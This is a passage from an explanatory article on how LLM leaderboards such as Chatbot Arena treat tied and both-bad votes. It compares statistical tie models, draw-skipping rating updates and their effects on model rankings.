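Chatbot Arena has also published ranks based on margins of error, in which several models can share first place. These ranks are only slightly harder to change. Huang and colleagues needed to remove 29 votes, or 0.05%, to change which models shared first place.

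### Tied votes and tied ranks

Two models that share a rank are also called tied, but a tied rank is different from a tied vote. A tied vote records one person's judgment of two answers, while a tied rank means there are too few votes, or too small a difference, to put two models in order. Models can share a rank even if nobody has voted for a tie between them. They can also have clearly different ranks when most of their votes are ties, if there are enough decisive votes and these favour one side.

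Chiang and colleagues originally gave each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. In November 2025, Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank orders models by their scores and gives each its own place. The rank spread shows the best and worst places that a model could have:

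- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own.
- The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own.

The sample output in *Arena-Rank* lists ratings for the ten leading models in the votes that LMArena released in July 2025. Applying the definitions to those ten gives these spreads for five of them:

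| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055 to 1,067 | 10 | 6 to 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is alone in first place. The March preview has the second-highest score, but its interval is wide enough that it could rank as low as sixth.

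Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. The March preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied by that definition, because either could be sixth. But the preview's interval starts at 1,082 and Flash's ends at 1,067, so the preview is clearly rated higher. The spreads overlap because each one allows for errors in the ratings of the models in between. Comparing two models' ratings and intervals is a better way to tell whether one is better than the other, and checking the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is better still.

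Counting ties as half-wins brings the ratings closer together, but it narrows the correct intervals by a similar proportion. If an evaluator used the coin-toss formula with one row per vote, the intervals would be too wide and too many models would share ranks. With the doubled rows, the intervals would be too narrow, and the leaderboard would give some models different ranks when the votes don't support a difference.

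## Thirty statistical models fitted to 1.4 million Arena votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted explicit tie models to Arena votes to see whether these models describe the votes better than the half-win rule and whether they rank the chatbots differently. The data cover 129 chatbots and 1,374,996 votes up to September 2024, of which 20.4% are ties. Voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, with an average of about 400 votes per compared pair.

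Ameli and colleagues compared 30 statistical models. Six are versions of Bradley-Terry, of which three count ties as half-wins and three drop them. The other 24 are versions of Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, and have between one and 2,580 tie parameters. Twenty of the 30 also allow some chatbots' performance to vary more than others', and this addition affects the rankings more than the treatment of ties does.

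### Were both-bad votes included?

Ameli and colleagues put the share of ties at over a third, instead of a fifth, on the slides for their talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They do not explain the difference, but the lower figure clearly describes the votes they fitted. The PyPI page for *leaderbot*, the software they released, lists the 20 highest-ranked chatbots, and ties make up between 20% and 25% of each one's votes.

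The most likely explanation is that the slides count both-bad votes as ties and the fitted data exclude them. Adding about 267,000 both-bad votes would raise the share of ties from 20.4% to a third. Both-bad votes would then make up 16% of 1.64 million votes, a plausible total for a site that had collected more than two million in its first year.

If so, the half-win fit in this comparison differs slightly from the one behind Arena's leaderboard, whose older code also scored both-bad votes as 0.5. The comparison also uses data with fewer ties than the leaderboard had, so it may understate how much the choice of tie rule matters.

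### Why one tie parameter fitted badly

With a single tie parameter, the tie rate can vary only with the gap in strength between two chatbots, and a small gap has little effect. If Rao and Kupper's model gives two equally strong chatbots a 22% chance of a tie, a gap of 100 Elo points lowers that chance only to 20%, and a gap of 200 points to 16%.

Tie rates differ much more among real pairs. Ameli and colleagues chart tie rates among 25 leading chatbots on a colour scale from 15% to 40%. These chatbots are fairly close in strength, so a model with one tie parameter predicts similar rates for most pairs. Its errors on ties were between 10% and 20%.

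A separate parameter for every pair would remove the errors, but it would need 3,455 parameters, many of them based on few votes.

### A tie parameter built from two chatbots

The compromise is a factored tie model, in which each chatbot contributes to the tie parameter of every pair it belongs to. For chatbots $i$ and $j$, the parameter is

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i.$$

In Rao and Kupper's model, $\eta_{ij}$ is the judge's threshold, and in Davidson's it is the logarithm of the tie parameter $\nu$. Each chatbot has a list of numbers $g_i$, which the software estimates from the votes, and a list of weights $\phi_i$ of the same length, which a cosine formula fixes in advance. That length is the number of factors. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

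Take three chatbots and one factor. The cosine formula gives A, B and C weights of 0.79, 0.58 and 0.21. Suppose that the estimated numbers are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The Rao-Kupper thresholds are then:

| Pair | Threshold | Chance of a tie if equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.66 | 32% |
| A and C | 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.28 | 14% |
| B and C | 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.20 | 10% |

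Raising C's number from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase its ties with A to 25% and with B to 18%, but ties between A and B would stay at 32%.

Ameli and colleagues also considered multiplying the two chatbots' contributions instead of adding them, but rejected this because one chatbot with a very low contribution would then lower the tie parameter in all its pairs, regardless of the opponent.

The small example could fit its pairs perfectly because three numbers are enough to match any three thresholds. The Arena data has 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs. One factor provides 129 numbers to fit those pairs, ten factors provide 1,290, and twenty provide 2,580.

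In the one-factor model, the cosine weights fall from their highest value for the first chatbot in the list to almost zero for the last, so two chatbots near the end can hardly have a large tie parameter. The order of the list therefore affects the fit. With four or more chatbots, one factor cannot give every pair the same threshold, so the original single-parameter model is not a special case of the one-factor model. In Rao and Kupper's version, the one-factor model fits the votes slightly worse than the original, despite having 128 more parameters.

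### A hundredfold improvement that hardly changes the likelihood

Ameli and colleagues report that the factored model cut errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. Yet the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the votes are under a model, fell by less than half a per cent. The table gives the results for models without covariance. The tie errors are typical differences between the predicted and actual number of ties in a pair, with more weight on pairs that met often:

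| Model | Tie parameters | Negative log-likelihood per vote | Tie error, fitted data | Tie error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 1 | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao-Kupper | 129 | 1.0106 | 99.2 | 74.3 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1,290 | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2,580 | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson | 1 | 1.0100 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson | 129 | 1.0077 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| Davidson | 1,290 | 1.0057 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
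| Davidson | 2,580 | 1.0052 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

For single pairs of chatbots, the errors in the fitted data fell by a factor of about six. The hundredfold improvement was in each chatbot's overall tie rate against all its opponents, which is easier to fit. Rao and Kupper's model, with one tie parameter, missed these overall rates by roughly 1% to 10% of their value, or at most about two percentage points on a tie rate of 22%.

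The factored model nearly matches each chatbot's overall tie rate almost by construction. In Davidson's version, the best fit makes each chatbot's tie errors cancel in a weighted sum over its opponents, with one such sum for every factor. The model can therefore predict too many ties against one opponent and too few against another and still reproduce the chatbot's overall rate.

The likelihood barely changed because individual votes are hard to predict even when the probabilities are right. A model that assigned equal probabilities to a win, a loss and a tie would have a negative log-likelihood of 1.0986 per vote, not far above the scores in the table. If a pair's true tie rate is 22% and a model predicts 20%, the error is worth correcting, but it adds only about 0.0012 to the negative log-likelihood per vote.

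Ties account for 0.3227 of the 1.0095 log loss in Rao and Kupper's original model and for 0.3192 of the total with twenty factors. Giving every pair the same 20.4% chance of a tie would make this contribution 0.3243. The original model therefore captured very little about which pairs tie more often, and even the best factored version removed only a small part of the uncertainty.

With 1.4 million votes, even a small improvement per vote is far too large to be luck. AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty of two points per parameter, is about 8,400 points better for ten factors than for the original Rao-Kupper model when calculated from all the votes. It is also better for ten factors than for twenty. The AIC figures on the PyPI page don't reflect these differences because the software uses the average log-likelihood per vote instead of the total. Those figures are almost exactly twice the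 number of parameters and hardly depend on how well a model fits.

### Ten factors predicted better than twenty

Ameli and colleagues also fitted every model to a random 90% of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. Using ten factors more than halved the tie errors in both families of models. With twenty factors, the errors rose back to about their original level, although these models fit the training data best in each family. For wins, losses and ties combined, Rao and Kupper's model had a held-out error of 52.8 with one tie parameter, 32.7 with ten factors and 53.0 with twenty.

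The twenty-factor model had started to fit noise in particular pairs. It has 2,709 parameters, including the strengths, for 3,455 pairs. The split probably held out whole pairs rather than individual votes, because holding out a tenth of each pair's votes would have produced much smaller errors. If so, the model had to predict how often two chatbots would tie without being fitted to any votes between them, which is hard for a model with so many parameters.

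Other measures make the gain from ten factors less certain. One is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares predicted and actual shares, here with equal weight for every pair. Lower scores are better. On held-out data, Rao and Kupper's model scored 3.17 with ten factors, no better than with one tie parameter (3.16), and it did worse with twenty factors (4.14). The best tie model was Davidson's with a single factor, at 2.76.

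PyPI shows a second test with 20% of the data held out. In that test, a single factor reduced the average tie error of one version of Davidson's model only from 33.0 to 31.6. On the paper's error measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, it reduced the same version's error from 70.2 to 45.0. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a small number of badly predicted pairs with many votes.

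The Bradley-Terry models have lower errors than any of these, but that does not mean they handle ties better. They predict only the share of wins for each pair, and Ameli and colleagues compare that prediction with the data after removing the ties or splitting them in half. Bradley-Terry gives ties a probability of zero, so PyPI lists its score on ties as infinite.

### Which chatbots changed places

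Describing ties better hardly changed the order of the chatbots. Ameli and colleagues compared all 30 rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The values ranged from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, two rankings disagree on the order of 2% of the pairs of chatbots, or about 165 of 8,256. If the disagreements were spread evenly, each chatbot would change order with two or three others.

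The leading chatbots kept their places more firmly than those further down. The table compares the Davidson ranking on the PyPI page with the ranking from Rao and Kupper's model with twenty tie factors and covariance:

| Chatbot | Davidson | Rao-Kupper, factored, with covariance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental version | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 |
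| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 16 | 15 |

The first six places are the same in both rankings. The chatbots that moved had nearly equal scores. In the Davidson ranking, Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.111, and the August version of GPT-4o scores 0.110. The leader is ahead of second place by 0.023.

Language models in the lower half of the rankings moved more. Gemma 2 2B is 67th under the factored Rao-Kupper model with covariance, but 59th in another ranking that Ameli and colleagues chart. The older GPT-4-0314 is 39th in the first ranking and 35th in the second.

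Ameli and colleagues took their representative ranking from the factored Rao-Kupper model with covariance because it fits the votes closely. But its Kullback-Leibler divergence on held-out data was 4.71, the worst of all 30 models, so it is a poor choice for prediction. An evaluator choosing one of these rankings would have better grounds for a version with fewer tie factors, though the top-ranked language models would probably be the same.

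### Covariance changed the rankings more than ties did

Ameli and colleagues grouped the 30 rankings by similarity to see why they differed. The first split separated the models with covariance from those without it, and the next separated two kinds of covariance. The number of tie factors had less influence than either distinction.

Covariance allows the gap between two chatbots' performances to vary more for some pairs than for others. The model divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of that gap:

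$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is chatbot $i$'s average score and $s_{ij}$ is the variance of the gap between the scores of chatbots $i$ and $j$. Leaving ties aside, an average gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the stronger chatbot a 62% chance of winning. If the two chatbots do well and badly on the same prompts, the gap varies less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same average gap gives the stronger chatbot a 73% chance.

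This can reorder chatbots with similar records. An erratic chatbot wins closer to half its comparisons than a steady one with the same average score. If the two have equally good results, the model therefore gives the erratic chatbot a higher average, which can rank it above the steady one.

The fuller kind of covariance changed the rankings more than any other feature but barely improved predictions on held-out data, so there is little reason to prefer the rankings from models that include it. Adding it to Bradley-Terry with half-wins reduced the error on the fitted data from 29.7 to 17.4, but the error on held-out data only from 27.4 to 27.1. In Rao and Kupper's model with ten tie factors, it reduced the held-out error from 32.7 to 32.0.

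Among the statistical models without covariance, those that the theory of tie models predicts should agree mostly produce similar rankings. Ameli and colleagues ordered the models so that similar rankings were next to each other. Davidson's model with one tie parameter was next to Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half-wins. Davidson's model with twenty factors, which has almost enough parameters to give each pair of language models its own tie parameter, was next to Bradley-Terry with ties dropped.

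### Similar tie rates protect the order

These rankings are stable in large part because the leading chatbots tie about equally often. The top 20 on PyPI's list all have tie rates between 20% and 25%, whereas models A and B in the earlier example, which swapped places when ties were dropped, had rates of 40% and 4%.

Suppose two chatbots at the ends of that range face the same opponents. The first ties 25% of its votes and wins 20 percentage points more than it loses. The second ties 20% and has a margin of 21 points, so it leads under the half-win rule. Dropping ties changes the margins to 26.7 and 26.3 points, which puts the first chatbot ahead. If the second chatbot's margin were 22 points, it would keep its lead. At these tie rates, dropping ties can reverse only leads of less than about five Elo points. Differences that small often fall within the margins of error, and many of the rank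 ranges Arena now publishes are wider than a place or two.

Tie rules are therefore unlikely to distort the rankings much on a large leaderboard whose chatbots have similar tie rates. If LMArena replaced its Bradley-Terry ratings with an explicit tie model, the leaders' rankings would probably change little, provided that their scores were as far apart as in September 2024. A contest for first place can be closer than that. Two GPT-4 versions traded first place when Huang and colleagues removed two votes. In these later rankings, they were only about three places apart, in the part of the table where scores differ by thousandths.

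The high correlations also say little about the gaps between chatbots. Dropping ties widens those gaps, but Kendall's correlation compares only the order.

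## An experiment that ignores draws when updating ratings

The tie models that Ameli and colleagues fitted allow some chatbots to tie more often than others, but none of them uses the question the visitor asked. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties depend more on the question than on the chatbots. Two models will probably both do well on a very easy question and give the same answer to a question with only one correct answer. A tie in either case doesn't mean that the models are equally good in general.

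If that is right, a rating system should not move two models closer together after a tie, usually called a draw in rating systems. Tang and colleagues replayed three sets of arena votes through four rating systems, once updating ratings after every vote and once leaving them unchanged after draws. Skipping the draws made the ratings slightly better at predicting votes.

### What a draw does to two Elo ratings

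Suppose two models draw, one rated 1,100 and the other 1,000, and the step size $K$ is 4, as on the early Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The higher-rated model's predicted score is 0.64 and a draw counts as 0.5, so it loses 4 × 0.14, or 0.56 points. The lower-rated model gains the same amount, and the gap shrinks from 100 points to 98.9. A win would have raised the higher-rated model's rating by 1.44 points, so about two and a half draws cancel one win.

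A single draw moves the two ratings only slightly closer, rather than equalising them as Tang and colleagues describe, and the stronger model's next win pushes them apart again. Over many battles, the gap settles where the predicted score matches the actual score, with each draw counted as half a win. If the system skips draws, which is the same as dropping ties one vote at a time, the gap instead settles where it matches the ratio of wins to losses. For two models with 50% wins, 20% losses and 30% draws, the gap is 108 points when draws update the ratings and 159 when they don't.

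Elo's method has no explicit formula for the chance of a draw, but Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out the one its updates imply. Apart from a change of scale, it is Davidson's model with the tie parameter fixed at 2, the value Edwards chose for chess. In the example, the stronger model would win 41% of its battles, lose 13% and draw 46%. Two equal models would draw half of their battles.

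Draws are rarer than that in most competitions, including the arenas. Szczecinski and Djebbi propose a version of Elo that still gives half a point for a draw but takes the predicted score from Davidson's model, which has an adjustable tie parameter. If a share $d$ of games are draws, a suitable value is about $2d/(1-d)$, or 1.08 when $d$ is 35%. This more realistic model of draws made little difference to forecasts over ten seasons of English Premier League football. Their measure of forecasting error averaged 0.97 with a parameter of 0.7, which suits football, and 0.98 with ordinary Elo ratings.

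### Four rating systems and three sets of votes

The votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The largest set has 106,000 battles between 55 text models, the second has 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and the third has 30,000 between 17 models that can interpret images. Draws make up roughly 30% to 40% of each set.

Besides Elo, Tang and colleagues tested Glicko-2, online Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is and how erratic a competitor's results are, and it adjusts a rating more when it is uncertain. Online Bradley-Terry uses the same kind of update as Elo on a different scale, with its own step size in place of $K$. TrueSkill represents each competitor's strength as a bell curve of possible values and treats a draw as two performances that fell within a set margin of each other.

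All four systems update the ratings after every vote, unlike Chatbot Arena's current leaderboard, which fits all its votes at once.

For each battle, the system first used only the current ratings to predict a win for one model, a win for the other or a draw. Tang and colleagues then compared the prediction with the vote and updated the ratings. Draws still counted towards the prediction score even when the system skipped them in its updates, so it could not improve its score just by avoiding the hardest cases.

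TrueSkill can predict draws with its own margin. For the other three systems, Tang and colleagues predicted a draw whenever the two models' chances of winning differed by no more than a set threshold. On the first 5% of each data set, they tried nine thresholds from 0.05 (a gap of up to 17 Elo points) to 0.45 (up to 168 points). They chose the one that worked best when draws updated the ratings, then used it both with and without draw updates, so that the tuning would not favour skipping draws.

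### The gain was about one percentage point

The table gives the accuracy on the search battles. The last two columns cover only decisive votes and require the system to pick a winner:

| System | All votes, draws used | All votes, random updates removed | All votes, draws skipped | Decisive votes, draws used | Decisive votes, draws skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 43.77% | 45.03% | 60.67% | 61.85% |
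| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 46.93% | 47.91% | 65.34% | 65.37% |
| Online Bradley-Terry | 46.28% | 46.23% | 47.29% | 64.61% | 65.06% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.85% | 46.90% | 64.69% | 65.37% |

Elo's gain of 1.09 percentage points comes to about 250 more correct predictions out of 22,800. Someone who predicted a draw every time would be right on 30% to 40% of the votes, so none of these systems predicts individual votes well.

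Across the three data sets, skipping draws raised accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 0.7% for Glicko-2, 1.1% for online Bradley-Terry and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains, so a rise in Elo's accuracy from 43.94% to 45.03% counts as 2.5%. Both measures of accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and data set. The exception was TrueSkill on the image battles, where accuracy on all votes rose but accuracy on decisive votes fell from 69.95% to 69.74%. Of the 23 gains, 18 were statistically significant.

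Skipping draws also means making fewer updates, so Tang and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the same number of updates at random, whether or not they came from draws. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.1%, so fewer updates alone cannot explain the gain.

### Wider gaps and a fixed margin

Skipping draws widens the gaps between ratings, which can change the accuracy even when the ratings are no better at identifying the stronger model. For the pair with 50% wins, 20% losses and 30% draws, updating on draws gives the models chances of winning of 0.65 and 0.35, a difference of 0.30. If the system predicts a draw whenever the difference is at most 0.35, it predicts a draw here and is right 30% of the time. Without draw updates, the chances are 0.71 and 0.29, a difference of about 0.43, so the system predicts a win for the stronger model. It is then right 50% of the time,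 even though both versions agree on which model is stronger.

Something similar seems to have happened with Glicko-2 on the search battles. Its accuracy on decisive votes rose only from 65.34% to 65.37%, but its accuracy on all votes rose by almost a percentage point. Nearly all of that gain must have come from changes in its draw predictions. Elo's gain is harder to explain this way, because Elo also became better at picking winners.

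Using a margin tuned with draw updates on should put the version that skips draws at a disadvantage, as Tang and colleagues intended. The disadvantage is certain only for the first 5% of the votes, when the ratings had had little time to spread out. A margin that worked well on those votes could be too wide later, and skipping draws would partly correct for the excess width.

Tang and colleagues also varied the margin and plotted accuracy on draws against accuracy on decisive votes. Skipping draws gave the better combination throughout, so a badly chosen margin probably doesn't fully explain the gains. But the gains in the table were all calculated with one margin per system and data set. Tuning the margin separately for each version would give a better estimate of how much an evaluator could gain.

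### Draws also shorten a rating's memory

The size of $K$ could explain some of the improvement on decisive votes. Every update reduces the influence of earlier votes on a rating. When a third of the updates come from draws, the rating depends on fewer decisive votes, and luck has more effect on which model is ahead.

Suppose two models meet repeatedly, 35% of their battles are draws, and the better model wins 60% of the rest. Once the ratings have settled, their gap keeps fluctuating around an average. A bell-curve approximation gives these results:

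| Treatment of draws | $K$ | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Time with the wrong model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 4 | 45 points | 21 points | 1.6% |
| Skipped | 4 | 70 points | 26 points | 0.4% |
| Half a point each | 2.6 | 45 points | 17 points | 0.4% |

Skipping draws makes the gap larger relative to its random fluctuations, so the wrong model is ahead less often. Reducing $K$ by 35% has the same benefit and keeps the draws. The control with random removals cannot show this effect, because it leaves the proportion of draws unchanged.

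Elo's results fit this explanation. Its update differs from online Bradley-Terry's only in scale, step size and the handling of draws. Yet Elo was more than two percentage points less accurate than online Bradley-Terry on the search battles, and it gained the most from skipping draws. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo may have gained most because it does not model uncertainty, but online Bradley-Terry doesn't either. A value of $K$ that was too large for these data would explain both Elo's lower accuracy and its larger gain. Tang and colleagues describe how they tuned the draw margin but not how they chose $K$. Their code is public, so other researchers could rerun the experiment with several values of $K$.

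Online Bradley-Terry may have had a handicap of its own. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the system makes one update for a decisive vote, but a win update and a loss update together for a draw. With step size $\eta$ and predicted score $e$, a draw then changes a rating by

$$\eta(1-e) + \eta(0-e) = 2\eta(0.5-e),$$

which is twice the change that a half-point would cause. Chatbot Arena's old code avoided this by doubling the decisive votes as well. Without that doubling, the update follows Wainer's "add" rule, and the familiar pair would settle at a gap of 82 points instead of 108. Some of the 1.1% gain may therefore come from removing draws that had too much weight, and a correctly weighted draw might do less harm.

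### Draws on easy and objective queries

In the second part of the study, Tang and colleagues examined which battles end in draws. They sampled 3,000 text battles and had GPT-4.1 rate each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other battles were draws, the rates would be about 48% and 47%, so visitors would still pick a winner about half the time.

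The link appears only at the ends of the scales. Queries rated 5 for subjectivity produced fewer draws, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing. At every other difficulty or subjectivity rating above 0, the draw rate did not differ significantly from the average.

How much this matters depends on how many queries are very easy. If a tenth of queries were very easy, with a draw rate of 48% for them and 35% for the rest, the overall rate would be 36.3%. The extra draws on easy queries would account for only 1.3 percentage points of that, or about one draw in 28. Most draws would need another explanation, such as answers that are equally good, visitors who cannot tell the answers apart, or features of the query not captured by the two ratings.

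Errors in GPT-4.1's ratings could hide part of the link, since mislabelled queries make the groups look more alike. The two ratios may also partly reflect the same queries, because a simple factual question is both easy and objective. Looking at each rating separately does not show whether ease still matters among equally objective queries.

The definition of a draw could also hide a stronger link between draws and query difficulty. A draw rate of 30% to 40% suggests that the data include both-bad votes, because ordinary ties made up only about a fifth of the votes that Ameli and colleagues fitted. Two models can both fail on a hard query or both succeed on an easy one, so combining these outcomes would make the draw rate vary less with difficulty than the rate of ordinary ties does.

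### Closeness still matters a little

Tang and colleagues also sorted all 106,000 text battles by the gap between the two models' ratings. The draw rate was close to average except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where it was 0.89 to 0.96 times the average. They conclude that draws have little to do with how close the models are in ability.

Tang and colleagues' figures do not rule out tie models in which a smaller rating gap makes a draw more likely. If Davidson's model gives two equally rated language models a 36% chance of a draw, it gives 35% at a gap of 100 Elo points and 32% at 200. The chance at 200 points is 0.90 times the chance at equal ratings, about as small a drop as they found. In the model that Elo's updates imply, the chance falls much more steeply, from 50% at equal ratings to 37% at a gap of 200 points, which is 0.73 times as high.

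A draw is evidence that two models are close in strength only to the extent that close models draw more often. If the draw rate were the same at every rating gap, a draw should leave both ratings unchanged. In these data the rate falls slowly as the gap grows, so Elo probably changes ratings too much after a draw. This is a good reason to give draws less weight, but not to ignore them completely.

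Correspondence chess has a similar problem. Players have days or weeks for each move and can usually consult chess engines. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between the top players end in draws. Two players who make near-perfect moves can draw even if one is better, much as two language models can both answer an easy question correctly.

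The International Correspondence Chess Federation asked Glickman to replace its Elo-based system in 2021. Glickman used a model in which draws become more common as the players get stronger. With the settings that predicted results best, two players rated 1,500 had a 42% chance of a draw, and two rated 2,500 had a 95% chance. A draw hardly changed the rating of a 2,500 player across a wide range of opponents, but a 1,500 player still gained modestly from a draw against a stronger opponent.

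The federation didn't adopt those settings, although they were the most accurate, because officials wanted ratings that members would accept. The settings would have pushed many strong players above 3,000 points, and officials thought that draws between top players changed the ratings too little. The version that the federation introduced in 2023 assumes draw rates of 60% and 80% at those two levels, so draws affect top players' ratings more.

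### Better predictions do not require a new ranking

Tang and colleagues measured how well the ratings predict votes but did not report whether any model changed rank. A system can predict more votes correctly because the gaps between its ratings are wider, even if the ranking stays the same. Evidence from ratings fitted to all votes at once suggests that leaving out ties changes the ranking little. Using about 1.8 million Arena votes, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between its main ratings and ratings that leave out all ties.

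Ratings that change after every vote are less stable, so two models with nearly equal ratings could swap ranks after a few battles whether or not draws are counted. To measure the effect of draws on rank, a researcher would have to compare the two versions at many points in time and check whether they disagree more often than two runs of the same version with the votes shuffled.

### Rating systems that take the query into account

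Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems take the properties of queries into account. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how strong each of 130 models would be on a given prompt. One version also predicts the prompt's tie parameter in Rao and Kupper's model.

Such a model automatically gives less weight to a draw that the prompt made likely. Suppose one model is twice as strong as another on two prompts, with a tie parameter of 4 on the easy one and 1.5 on the hard one:

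| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 33% | 57% |
| Weaker model wins | 11% | 25% |
| Draw | 56% | 18% |
| Pull of one draw towards equal strength | 0.22 | 0.32 |

In Rao and Kupper's method, a draw pulls two language models' strengths together in proportion to the difference between the models' chances of winning. That difference is 22 percentage points on the easy prompt and 32 on the hard one, so a draw on the easy prompt has about two thirds as much effect. Another draw would have almost no effect on a prompt so easy that nearly every battle ended in one. The method therefore achieves much of what Tang and colleagues want without discarding draws on harder prompts.

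Frick and colleagues tested the method on 41,507 votes they had held back. It predicted these votes much better than a single leaderboard did, and its improvement over the leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over assigning equal chances to every outcome. The result does not show how much the tie parameter contributed, because the method also predicts different strengths for each prompt.

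A newer method, *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model's chance of success depends on how far its ability exceeds the question's difficulty, and the predicted preference between two models depends on the difference between their chances.

For example, two models with abilities of 2 and 1 succeed 99% and 98% of the time on a question of average sharpness with a difficulty of −3. With the method's default scale, the stronger model's answer is preferred 51% of the time. On an equally sharp question with a difficulty of 1.5, the models succeed 62% and 38% of the time, and the preference for the stronger model rises to 73%. The models look almost equal on the easier question and clearly different on the harder one, as Tang and colleagues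 would expect.

*DualEval* also leaves draws out when it fits preferences between answers. When its developers put them back, its accuracy in predicting preferences between pairs of answers changed only slightly. A separate model scored every answer, and the developers labelled a pair a draw when the two scores were closer than a chosen cut-off. Because no person voted for these draws, the test does not replicate Tang and colleagues' experiment.

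## Votes that both answers are bad

Visitors to Chatbot Arena who vote for a tie compare two answers with each other, while those who vote that both are bad compare them with a personal standard. LMArena describes the latter case as two responses that "aren't up to your standards". The site's older code scored both verdicts as half a win for each model, although a both-bad vote does not mean that the answers are equal. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's votes, Gostev (2026) gives the example of two jokes, one less bad than the other but neither worth using.

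Both-bad votes are nearly as common as ordinary ties. To find out whether people had become harder to please, Chen and colleagues took 1.8 million blind votes from Arena's public log. The votes were cast between May 2023, just after the site added the both-bad button, and August 2024. Of these, 17.0% were both-bad and 18.7% were ties.

### Comparing each pair of models with itself

When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the company may have changed the model, or the users may have come to expect more. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues kept only models with fixed versions, meaning dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose developers had published a single set of weights. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

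The regression estimates a separate average share of both-bad votes for each pair of models, and how that share changes from month to month. A pair of weak models may receive many both-bad votes, but showing that pair more often late in the period cannot by itself create a trend.

The site showed few pairs for the whole period. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and about half were on pairs shown for at most a little over two months. The regression therefore estimates the long trend from many shorter, overlapping ones.

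### A threshold for acceptable answers

Chen and colleagues explain a both-bad vote with a threshold. A voter perceives the quality of the two answers as $q_a$ and $q_b$, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches $r$. The voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Suppose a voter would score two answers 6 and 4 out of 10, and considers any answer below some threshold bad. With a threshold of 5, the first answer wins. With a threshold of 7, the voter votes that both are bad, although the first answer is still two points ahead. Rao and Kupper's threshold instead applies to the difference between the answers and produces ordinary ties.

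For a fixed pair of models, both-bad votes can become more common because voters demand more or because they look more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for both changes. The answers can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts or a change in how the site runs the models.

### More rejections but the same winners

The table gives the trends for pairs of unchanged models, in percentage points per month. The last row covers only pairs at least 20 Elo points apart.

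| | Average | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-bad votes | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Decisive votes | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Ordinary ties | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The share of both-bad votes rose and the share of decisive votes fell, while the share of ties stayed flat. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the both-bad share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

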